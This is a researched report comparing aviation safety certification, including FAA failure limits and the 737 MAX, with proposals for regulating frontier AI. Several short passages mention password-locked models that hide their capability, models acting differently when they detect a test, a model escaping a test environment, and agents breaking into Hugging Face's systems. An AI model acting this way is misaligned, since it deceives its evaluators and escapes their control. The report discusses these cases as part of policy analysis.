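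### Once in a billion flight hours

The strictest requirement concerns failures of the aircraft's systems, such as its flight controls or electrical power. Engineers list the ways in which these systems could fail, which they call failure conditions, and sort them by severity. The worse the effect, the rarer the condition has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits:

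| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10^-3 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 10^-5 |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope fully, a few deaths or serious injuries | 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10^-9 |

The last figure, one in a billion, dates from the 1960s and started as a rough guess. British officials writing the standard for Concorde estimated that a severe accident happened about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of such accidents. They therefore set the limit for severe accidents caused by system faults at one in ten million flight hours, or 10^-7 per hour. Because checking the combined probability of every possible fault proved impractical, they assumed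 that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and limited each to a hundredth of that rate, or 10^-9 per hour.

Suppose the company sells 1,000 of its jets, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 20 years:

1,000 × 3,000 × 20 = 6 × 10^7 flight hours

Over 6 × 10^7 hours, a failure condition with a probability of exactly 10^-9 per hour should occur 6 × 10^7 × 10^-9 = 0.06 times, so there is about a 1 in 17 chance that any of the jets ever has it. If the design has 100 such conditions, the expected number of catastrophes is 6. The FAA says that these figures are not goals for the accident rate, and that aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in practice.

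Nobody can test an aircraft for long enough to confirm a failure probability of 10^-9 per flight hour. By Boeing's count, the world's large Western-built jets have flown 1.97 billion hours since 1959, so a failure condition with that probability would be expected to occur about twice in all those hours. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often several would fail together.

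That calculation depends heavily on maintenance. Suppose a pump and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours (an invented figure). If the crew checks both before every one-hour flight, the chance of losing both on the same flight is at most about 10^-5 × 10^-5, or 10^-10. If mechanics instead check the backup only every 1,000 hours, and nobody would notice a failure in between, the backup has on average had 500 hours in which to fail. The chance that it is already broken is then about 500 × 10^-5, or 0.5%. The chance of losing both rises to 0.005 × 10^-5, or 5 × 10^-8 per hour, which is fifty times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The manufacturer would have to require a check every 20 hours or redesign the system.

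Multiplying the probabilities is also valid only if the two pumps fail independently, which they don't if one fire could destroy both. The FAA therefore first requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Meeting the numerical limit is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

Some risks can't be usefully quantified. The FAA does not think anyone can yet calculate how often pilots make mistakes. It can't work out a probability for every kind of emergency evacuation, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests for evacuation equipment. No one can test every state of a complex, integrated system, so the company can use development assurance, a strict, documented process for writing and checking the requirements and the design. The process gets stricter as the consequences of an error get worse.

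Safety calculations can be badly wrong even when everybody follows the rules. Boeing's 787 used lithium-ion batteries, for which the FAA wrote a special condition. Boeing had calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013 it happened twice within ten days, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. The FAA grounded the aircraft for three months.

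### After the aircraft enters service

Approval of a design is never final. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in a type already in service, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order that requires every operator to inspect or repair the aircraft, or to fly it differently. After a Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, investigators suspected that the rudder had moved by itself. FAA records show that a directive in January 1997 required operators to adopt a procedure for regaining control, in which pilots lower the nose, apply maximum power and stop trying to hold altitude. The procedure was crude, but it was available years before the redesigned rudder controls that the agency later ordered.

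A grounding bans a type of aircraft from flying until someone finds a fix. In November 2025, an engine came off a UPS MD-11 cargo plane as it took off from Louisville. Boeing lists 14 deaths from the accident. Within days, the FAA grounded all MD-11s. A regulator can do this because it knows where every aircraft is, and because a parked aircraft is safe.

Accident investigators work separately from the regulator, which matters because the regulator's own mistakes may be among the causes. But in its early years the Aeronautics Branch investigated crashes itself and kept its findings secret, according to Johnson's history in NASA's archive. Since 1967 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can't make rules or punish anyone, has investigated accidents. It publishes what it thinks caused each accident and recommends changes, often to the FAA.

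The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) blames the collision between an Army helicopter and an airliner on a helicopter route that the FAA had placed directly beneath a runway's approach path, with nothing in the procedures to keep the two kinds of traffic apart. The FAA had data showing repeated close encounters there but did not analyse them properly, and it did not act on warnings from its own local controllers. The Army had failed to notice that its helicopters routinely flew above the permitted altitude. The board made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. The accident was the deadliest in US aviation since 2001, and it was the kind of military-civilian collision that had led Congress to create the FAA.

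Regulators also try to learn from accidents that almost happen. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks before, but the warning had stayed within that airline. The FAA responded by funding a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can describe their own errors to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. NASA is a better recipient than the FAA because it cannot take away a pilot's licence. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days.

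### The accident record

In 1959, early in the jet age, commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures. By 1969 they had fewer than five, according to Boeing data cited by the Flight Safety Foundation. The rate has since continued to fall, but more slowly. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the fatal accident rate for 2016 to 2025 was 60% lower than for the previous decade, although departures rose by 22%.

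IATA (2026), the airlines' international trade association, also counts turboprops, which have propellers and a worse safety record. It reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one per 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

Figures for a single year are much less reliable. IATA counts eight fatal accidents in 2025, up from seven in 2024, with 394 deaths on board. ICAO, quoted in Human Progress' *Global Airline Safety Improved as Accident Rates Fell in 2025*, counts four, down from ten. Boeing lists three, with 67 deaths on board. Its list leaves out turboprops. It also leaves out the June 2025 crash of Air India flight 171, which killed 241 people on board a Boeing 787, because an international study group had not yet categorized the accident. Boeing's table therefore still shows no 787 destroyed in an accident. The exclusion follows Boeing's stated rules,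 but the table would mislead anyone who read nothing else.

Accident rates also vary greatly by region. Over the last five years, airlines based in Africa had 9.37 accidents of all kinds per million flights, while airlines based in North Asia had 0.18. African airlines use more turboprops, but even for jets alone, their accident rate is nearly 40 times as high.

### How much of this did regulation achieve?

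The accident rate fell most steeply in the 1960s, just after Congress created the FAA. The agency's effect is hard to measure because airlines were switching to jets at the same time. Jet engines were more reliable than the big piston engines they replaced, and jets could fly above much of the bad weather. Radar was also spreading, pilots were gaining experience with the new aircraft, and simulators were improving. No comparable country had jets but no regulator, so the FAA's effect can't be isolated by comparing countries.

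Accounts differ on what made flying safer. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* calls the new technology in each generation of aircraft a key reason, though Airbus sells new aircraft and so has an interest in this explanation. *Divided by Design* (Woolard, 2026), an undergraduate history thesis, argues that reforming the institutions was the necessary first step, especially separating the regulator from the investigators.

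Boeing's data on the 737 give some support to Airbus's claim. The first generation, from the 1960s, has had 0.87 fatal accidents that destroyed the aircraft per million departures, the second 0.27 and the third 0.08. The same agency certified all three, so having a regulator cannot by itself explain the improvement. But later generations also had to meet newer rules and flew in a better air traffic system, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of technology.

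The regional figures suggest that design approval is only part of what makes flying safe. Boeing and Airbus sell jets with the same type certificates to airlines in Africa and North Asia, so the large difference in safety between these regions must come mostly from how people fly, maintain and supervise the aircraft, and from airports, fleet age and national wealth. IATA also found that countries had completed 63% of the accident reports they owed under the Chicago Convention for 2019 to 2023, but African countries had completed only 19%. This correlation doesn't show that weak investigation causes accidents, because a poor country may have both weak investigators and bad runways.

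Commercial incentives must have helped make flying safer, since an airline that has a crash loses passengers, faces lawsuits and pays higher insurance premiums. The airlines of the 1920s asked for regulation partly because these incentives were not enough. A careful airline cannot stop a careless one from scaring the public, or keep air force jets out of its flight path.

Industry and regulators often did different parts of the same job, so their contributions to safety are hard to separate. A private engineering team developed the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots when they are about to fly into terrain, in the late 1960s. Some airlines bought it voluntarily. The FAA made it compulsory for large airliners after the 1974 crash near Washington, which put it in the aircraft of airlines that would not have paid for it otherwise. No evidence supports attributing a specific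 percentage of the total safety improvement to regulation, but the improvement would be hard to explain without it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, the fourth generation of the 737, broke the trend. For every million departures, it has had 0.27 fatal accidents that destroyed the aircraft, more than three times the rate of the previous generation. That rate is based on only two crashes, but both had the same cause, which should have been found during certification.

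Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose back down. The company badly wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training.

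Boeing applied for an amendment to the 737 type certificate, which dates from 1967. The FAA requires a new certificate only if a change is so extensive that the design needs a substantially complete investigation. An amendment saves a great deal of work, but it focuses the review on what the manufacturer says has changed.

Boeing's own employees also did much of the checking. The FAA has used private deputies for decades, because it can't employ enough engineers to examine every detail and the people who know a design best usually work for its manufacturer. Under the arrangement in force since 2009, Boeing selected, managed and paid a unit of employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. By the end of the MAX programme, the FAA had delegated most of the certification plans to this unit, including the work on MCAS.

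At first, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by 2.5 degrees, which it could do repeatedly. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but the FAA group that decided on pilot training did not, and it agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group.

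The software took its readings from one sensor on the nose, although the aircraft had two. The rule against single failures did not prevent this because it applies only to catastrophic conditions, and Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as major. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. A House committee reported in September 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

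On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots of an existing procedure. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 the same thing happened to Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died, bringing the total to 346. China grounded the MAX the next day, the EU on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March.

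The first crash resulted from a failure of certification. The second is harder to excuse, because by then the FAA knew the cause of the first and had made its own alarming estimate of the risk. Boeing also had a strong commercial reason to avoid the disaster, which cost it more than $20 billion. Neither regulation nor this incentive prevented the crashes, partly because the people under pressure to meet the schedule controlled so much of what everyone else knew.

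The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once per event and can't overpower the pilot, and pilots must train in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. The FAA may not delegate work on critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Congress kept delegation because ending it would have required a far larger FAA.

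The FAA took years to work out the details of the Act, and did not require manufacturers to run a formal system for finding and managing safety risks until April 2024. In August 2024, it carried out another part of the Act by issuing guidance on system failures, in which it told manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times clearly.

These reforms mostly concerned design. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new MAX over Oregon, killing nobody, because workers at Boeing's factory had left out the four bolts that should have held it in place. The design was sound, but the aircraft did not match it. Production approval and the individual airworthiness certificate are supposed to guarantee that match. The FAA had been issuing every MAX's airworthiness certificate itself since 2019, and its inspectors had missed the fault too. After the accident, the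 FAA limited production to 38 aircraft a month and sent more inspectors to the factory. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue certificates again in alternate weeks.

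## What carries over from aviation to AI, and what does not

People use the aviation analogy to argue both that a valuable technology can meet a strict safety standard and still flourish, and that the FAA's procedures, or similar ones, would work for AI. Amodei relies on both claims in his June 2026 essay. He groups AI with cars, aircraft and drugs as "powerful technologies essential to the modern economy" that can kill many people if designed or run badly, and he wants AI regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA.

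Aviation shows that an industry can grow huge under very strict rules. But one success doesn't show how often strict rules and growth go together. American nuclear power is the usual counterexample. *Certified Safe*, which favours licensing AI, says approval regulation held nuclear power back, though it adds that stagnating electricity generation may have mattered too. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that documentation rules for aircraft software helped innovation by making companies less uncertain about their liability, but they offer no measurements.

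The second claim is true only if AI shares the features that make the FAA's procedures work. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, just as someone can want strict rules for medicines without wanting them tested like aircraft. The differences between chatbots and aeroplanes are therefore a weak argument against oversight in general.

### A certificate for a frontier model

*Certified Safe* is the fullest attempt to adapt the FAA's process to AI. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy. The agency would take each model through five phases, and the company would need its approval in each phase before moving on to the next.

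In the first phase, the company discusses its plans with the agency and reports how much compute it intends to use. The full process applies if that amount exceeds 10^26 FLOP. The agency could also apply it to a slightly smaller model or one with an unusual design.

The company must then apply for permission to train. Its application describes the model, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. It also forecasts what the model will be able to do at several points during training, and a board of officials and outside experts checks the forecasts. A company that overestimates the model's abilities has to pay for safeguards it doesn't need, and one that underestimates them may have to stop training. If a model matched the best existing ones a third of the way through training, the board could order a pause. This step goes beyond aircraft certification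 because a half-built aircraft endangers few people outside the factory, whereas a thief could copy a half-trained model and use it.

During training, the agency and the company write two documents. The certification basis, written mainly by the agency, lists the requirements for release. The certification plan, written mainly by the company, sets out an experiment or argument for each requirement. The FAA's requirements can be very specific. For example, emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The Airbus A380 also had to meet 32 special conditions. *Certified Safe* calls for AI requirements that are just as testable but doesn't propose a list, which is the hardest part of adapting aviation certification to AI. It says an adequate list would probably be longer than the whole report.

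After training, the company runs the experiments, trying to bring out the model's worst behaviour, and argues that the results satisfy each requirement. The agency gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the company which ones. It can also add tests of its own. If the model fails, the company can retrain it but must then repeat a large share of the tests, so it may prefer to ask for a narrower release instead.

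A model that passes receives a deployment card, which states the conditions under which the company may release it. Any other deployment is illegal. The card comes with instructions for continued safety. The company must retest the model as new tools and techniques appear, report incidents and admit inspectors. If the company breaks the conditions, the agency can fine it or suspend or revoke the certificate.

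*Certified Safe* grades twelve obstacles to this scheme and considers five of them "deep", meaning that the scheme can't succeed without much more work on them:

- A company could secretly use an uncertified model, especially inside its own offices, or substitute one for the model the agency approved.
- Nobody knows how to write a complete list of requirements.
- Nobody has reliable experiments to show that a model meets them.
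- The compute threshold becomes outdated. The report cites a 2024 projection that abilities which then cost more than $150 million to train would cost $1 million by 2028.
- The delay and expense could cost the United States its lead in AI.

An AI company might be able to cheat on tests, as Volkswagen did. Volkswagen put software in 11 million vehicles to reduce their emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators found out when an employee disobeyed his supervisors. Researchers have shown that a developer can "password-lock" a model so that it seems less capable until someone enters the password. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends protecting whistleblowers and using technical checks to confirm that the certified model is the one in use.

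The second and third obstacles weaken the analogy most, because a certificate is worth little if the requirements are incomplete or the tests don't work.

### Causes, designs and tests

Aircraft engineers can usually trace a failure to a part, a procedure or a piece of code. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains that in aviation's most critical software, every piece of code must correspond to a written requirement, and every requirement to a test. Code that serves no requirement counts as a defect even if it works. A neural network can't meet this standard, because its behaviour comes from weights that nobody wrote. Europe's aviation regulator has acknowledged the problem, describing the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

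Engineers can sometimes get around this when the task is narrow. One collision-avoidance system for drones uses a neural network to reproduce a large table of correct manoeuvres, and its designers can check the network against the table for every possible input. Even then, the assurance depends on the table's assumptions, such as perfect sensors. Frontier models can't be checked this way because they have no such table.

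Regulators can't copy the FAA's failure calculations for AI, because nobody can predict an AI system's failures from its design. If anything, that is a reason for more outside scrutiny. Drug regulators already approve medicines that scientists only partly understand, relying on clinical trials to measure the effects on patients.

Drug regulators at least know where to look for harm. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, give the example of liver damage, which researchers have studied for decades and can measure. With frontier AI, people may identify a danger but be unable to estimate its probability, or may not think of it at all. Banking regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but the tests didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. An AI regulator could make the same kind of mistake even with a long list of requirements.

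The FAA and the FDA also benefit from regulating stable products. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, and an aircraft manufacturer needs permission to change a certified design. AI developers keep adjusting their models, and customers connect them to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes evidence harder to combine. Thousands of patients who take the same pill provide comparable data, while an incident with one version of a model may provide little evidence about the same model with different tools.

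The speed of AI development makes this worse. Clinical trials can take a decade in total, whereas Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 between June and November 2026. A certificate that took even one year to obtain would often cover a model that the company had already replaced. That is a reason to approve a company's procedures as well as its models, and to decide in advance which changes require new tests. The changes still need examining, because a small one can become large, as a software change did on the 737 MAX.

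Agreed tests are harder to do without. An aircraft manufacturer and the FAA agree on the test method and pass criteria beforehand, but AI developers still choose many of their own methods and criteria. AI is easier to test than an aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run a model thousands of times in an afternoon. A developer can easily do the 30,000 or so runs needed to show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses, provided none of the runs fails. But the result holds only if the runs resemble real use, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

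The lack of good tests weakens the case for any approval regime, including one modelled on drug approval, because a regulator with poor tests will block some harmless models and certify some dangerous ones. Poor tests weaken the case for inspections and disclosure much less, because these help to show how poor the tests are and may lead to better ones.

### Uses, attackers and identical copies

An airliner has a fairly definite job, so engineers can list the conditions it will meet. A frontier model may write a wedding speech for one person and malware for the next. A deployment card can specify who gets access and which tools the model may use, but its writers can't foresee what people will ask for. Medicines have a milder form of this problem, because doctors can prescribe a drug for a purpose the regulator never considered. Carpenter and Ezell note that professional standards and the courts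 restrain doctors, and that similar institutions for AI are still at an early stage. The FAA's method therefore needs support from rules about particular uses, such as medical advice. Oversight of the model itself still makes sense, because some dangerous abilities matter in almost any setting.

Attackers are a bigger problem for the FAA's approach, which deals mostly with accidents, because people deliberately search for a model's weakest point. Suppose that one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. Ordinary customers will hardly ever type it, but once somebody finds it and posts it online, any attacker can use it until the developer fixes the flaw. A low failure rate in tests with ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards will stop attackers.

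Aviation relies mostly on other measures, such as passenger screening, to stop deliberate attacks. Some of those measures have created new dangers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors, and in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out his captain and crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board. AI safeguards can also create new dangers. For example, keeping detailed records of what users ask helps to catch attackers, but thieves could steal those records.

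The risk of misuse strengthens the case for oversight where a developer controls access to a dangerous ability that criminals can't easily get elsewhere, but weakens the case for national licensing where criminals can get it from a foreign company or a published model. Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules would probably matter far more for AI than they do for medicines, because harm from AI can spread so easily across borders.

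Aviation also learned from accidents that were terrible but limited. A crash might kill a few hundred people, and then investigators would find the cause and regulators would change the rules. AI produces plenty of small incidents to learn from, but the worst disaster could be the first of its kind. Small incidents help prevent it only if they share some of its causes. A model that breaks out of a test environment may reveal a weakness that would matter in a disaster, but even many wrong answers about tax law probably won't.

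Carpenter and Ezell want regulators to learn by experiment and build up a regime gradually, but they admit that the most severe risks could create conditions that are hard to escape, and that the most catastrophic ones may call for stricter rules from the start. If such risks are real, waiting for the kind of experience that made flying safe would be a mistake. But without that experience, nobody can promise that the early rules will work.

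Identical copies make small accidents even less useful as a warning. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure in any year. If the copies fail independently, there is about one failure a year on average. The chance of ten years without a failure is about 1 in 22,000, so a clean record would be good evidence that the model was safer than expected. Now suppose that all the copies share a flaw and fail together. The average is still one failure a year, but each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 10,000 copies fail at once. The chance of ten years without a failure is then 99.9%, so a clean record would be almost no evidence that the model was safer than expected.

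Aircraft of the same type share flaws too. All the 737 MAX aircraft had the same dangerous software, but it caused a crash only when a sensor also failed. The two crashes were more than four months apart, which gave regulators a chance to act. Copies of an AI model might all respond to the same event within minutes. AI regulators therefore need to know how many hospitals, banks or power companies depend on one model, and a design certificate doesn't include that information. As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, licensing could add to the danger by leaving fewer models on the market.

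### Recalling a model

In 1937 an American company sold a medicine that contained a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. As *Certified Safe* recounts, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who recovered all 234 gallons still in circulation. They could do this because each bottle was in one place, and once they had taken it, nobody could drink from it.

Published model weights differ from aircraft because anyone can copy them and keep the copy on a computer with no internet connection. A regulator may order the developer to take down its own copy, but has no list of the others. A developer that finds a flaw can publish a corrected model, but nobody has to switch to it.

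The safeguards may not survive either. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined twenty ways of governing models while they are in use and found that fine-tuning removes the controls built into the model. Controls outside the model, such as a provider's monitoring of its customers, can survive fine-tuning, but they don't affect someone who runs a downloaded copy on their own computer.

A model that stays on the developer's servers is much easier to withdraw than an aircraft, because the company can switch it off for everyone. Fable 5 became unavailable worldwide in June 2026 after a single government directive. Regulators would therefore have real power to ground such a model, although doing so would harm some customers, especially those who had come to depend on it.

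Because published weights cannot be recalled, regulators cannot rely on an FAA-style grounding order after publication, which strengthens the case for testing a model first. One compromise would be to let a developer offer a model through its own servers for some months before publishing the weights. The public would get the benefits of an open model later, but some flaws would come to light while the developer could still withdraw it. Theft of the weights could defeat this plan, so *Certified Safe* calls for security checks before training begins.

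### Medicines, reactors and dangerous materials

The FDA, like the FAA, practises approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell argue that its power to require tests and its power to refuse approval reinforce each other. Companies test more than they otherwise would because they need to persuade the regulator, and they have a reason to behave well because they will soon need approval for another product. This incentive should work on AI companies too, since they depend on regularly releasing new models.

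Other conditions are less favourable. Approval works best when the regulator can identify the product and the company, see what the company is developing and testing, and measure the risks. Frontier AI partly meets these conditions, because only a few companies build the largest models and the computing power they need is hard to hide. But the risks are hard to measure, and small changes to a finished model are much harder to notice than a large training run. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the conditions for an effective approval regime may not exist yet, but say it is too early to conclude that they never will.

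The FDA's history supports that caution. In 1906 the federal government gained the power to remove bad medicines from the market, but companies didn't have to show that new drugs were safe until 1938, after the poisoning disaster, or that they worked until 1962. Better statistics and clinical trials made the stricter rules possible. Unless a disaster comes first, AI regulators might similarly start with reporting and inspections and add approval as the tests improve.

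Even a mature regulator struggles with duties that continue after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI agency that approved a model on the promise of later tests should expect some of the same trouble.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison than aviation for rare disasters. Its regulators can't wait for data from many meltdowns, and operators have to guard against sabotage as well as accidents. Kierans and colleagues add that an operator remains liable for harm caused by outsiders if its security was inadequate. But a 1957 US law caps liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry can obtain, so victims of a large enough accident could not recover all their losses. Nor could victims of an AI disaster that cost more than the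 developer was worth.

Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so that serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. An AI company could likewise complete every required test while avoiding the questions most likely to delay a release.

Amodei limits the comparison with cars, aircraft and drugs to "the current stage of the exponential", and Axios reports that he thinks more aggressive regulation might be necessary if AI becomes more of a threat. The rules for nuclear material, as opposed to nuclear power, are a possible model. Governments regulate who may possess nuclear material, how much they have and how they guard it, because it is dangerous even when nobody is using it. International guidelines put two kilograms of plutonium in the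 category that needs the strictest protection.

Laboratories use a similar system for microbes, with four biosafety levels. The precautions increase with the danger, from ordinary good practice at the lowest level to sealed suits or cabinets at the highest. Anthropic loosely modelled the levels in its 2023 safety policy on these. *Certified Safe* uses the same idea when it proposes approving data centres according to the strength of the attackers they can keep out. For a model that is dangerous while the company is still studying it, biosafety levels are a better fit than an aircraft certificate, which mainly concerns the finished product.

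The comparison with plutonium has limits too. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original untouched, whereas even a small theft of plutonium leaves the owner with less material, which an inspector may notice. The comparison also lacks the most attractive feature of the aviation analogy. Aircraft certification lets millions of people use a dangerous technology safely, while controls on nuclear material keep almost everyone away from it. Treating a model like plutonium would therefore require much stronger evidence of danger than treating it like an airliner.

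### Safety arguments, investigations and reports

Some of aviation's practices don't depend on stable designs or precise failure rates. One is the safety case, which nuclear power also uses. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces it to industries such as energy and transport, where companies once showed that a product was safe mainly by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that companies were following the rules without thinking about the safety of the whole system. A safety case requires the company to explain why the system is safe enough, and a reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing.

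Buhl and colleagues sketch how this could work for AI. The objective might be to keep the yearly chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The company could argue that the model lacks the abilities such an event would require, and support this with tests and reports from outside experts. The case would also state its scope, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are active. The company would have to write a new case after a set amount of further training, or if the ways people use the model improved more than it had allowed for.

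The figure of one in ten million is only an illustration, and no present test could confirm it. A safety case would make the guesswork easier to inspect but wouldn't remove it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics say safety cases can create false assurance because good ones are so hard to write or review. Nobody yet knows how to argue convincingly that much more dangerous models are safe.

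Zietsman proposes applying aviation's standards to the documents that govern AI systems, since the standards can't be applied to the systems themselves. One such document is the system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before a customer starts using it. These instructions don't change from one answer to the next, so a reviewer can check whether they define success, set limits and explain how someone will verify the results. Aviation also has rules for when a software tool's approval lapses. A company that changes the conditions in which it uses the tool has to show that the approval still holds.

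Zietsman scored 34 governance documents on seven criteria and found that 32 of them got less than half the available points. None included a condition for expiry or review. This is weak evidence of a safety problem because the sample is small, AI models did the scoring, and Zietsman designed the criteria and is promoting them as a framework. Zietsman concedes the circularity and has no data linking low scores to failures. Even a perfect document can't force a model to follow it. Still, requiring an expiry condition would be easy, and it would address the real problem of approvals that outlast the circumstances they were written for.

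Independent investigation carries over well to AI because it starts from something that has already happened. Investigators can find out why a model deleted a company's files or helped someone break into a bank without having a complete list of future dangers. But they need records, much as crash investigators need flight recorders. A provider can keep logs of what its model did, but there may be none for a downloaded model. Ansari also points out that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run.

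Confidential incident reporting may be the easiest practice to copy, but *Certified Safe* leaves out an important protection for those who report. Its proposed agency can use a database of accidents and near misses when it decides on later certificates, so a company that reported honestly could make its next model harder to approve. Aviation reduced this problem by sending pilots' reports to NASA instead of the FAA. An AI reporting system could also send reports to a separate body, while still requiring companies to tell the regulator about serious harm. It would have to keep new attack methods out of its published reports until developers had a chance to defend against them.

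## Who tests the model, and who may block its release

A manufacturer can't sell a new airliner until the FAA approves the design. No American law gives a regulator that power over frontier models. Three states have passed laws that require developers to disclose what they know, and the federal government relies on voluntary agreements backed by considerable pressure. The European Commission can make a company withdraw a model from the EU market. The state, federal and European arrangements all depend heavily on tests that developers run on their own models.

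### The laws in force

The table covers the EU's rules for models with systemic risk and the three state laws, two of which take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
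| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much like California's, but with 72 hours to report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Much like California's, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |

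Developers of these models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025. As adopted in 2024, the Act allowed the Commission to start fining them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

American fines are small for large AI companies. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the Illinois maximum at $3 million for a repeat violation, which is 0.03% of a year's revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $300 million. A violation could still damage the company's reputation or help people who sue it, but the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major release.

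The Illinois audit is also narrow. According to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published, and the auditor then reports on whether the developer substantially complied with its own safety plan. A developer could therefore pass by following a weak plan. The public will learn a little more from the developer's reports on new models. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, these must include the results of the developer's risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part.

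*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the thinking behind California's law. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and publish the evidence. Public bodies then check what the companies say. This checking is the less developed part of the approach, and Singer and colleagues write that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

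When OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, the incident exposed gaps in these laws. Californian officials said it fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of this and similar incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, the victims and government evaluators.

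### What the federal government does

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary system for testing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of the models' hacking ability, so the public can't see where this capability threshold lies. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

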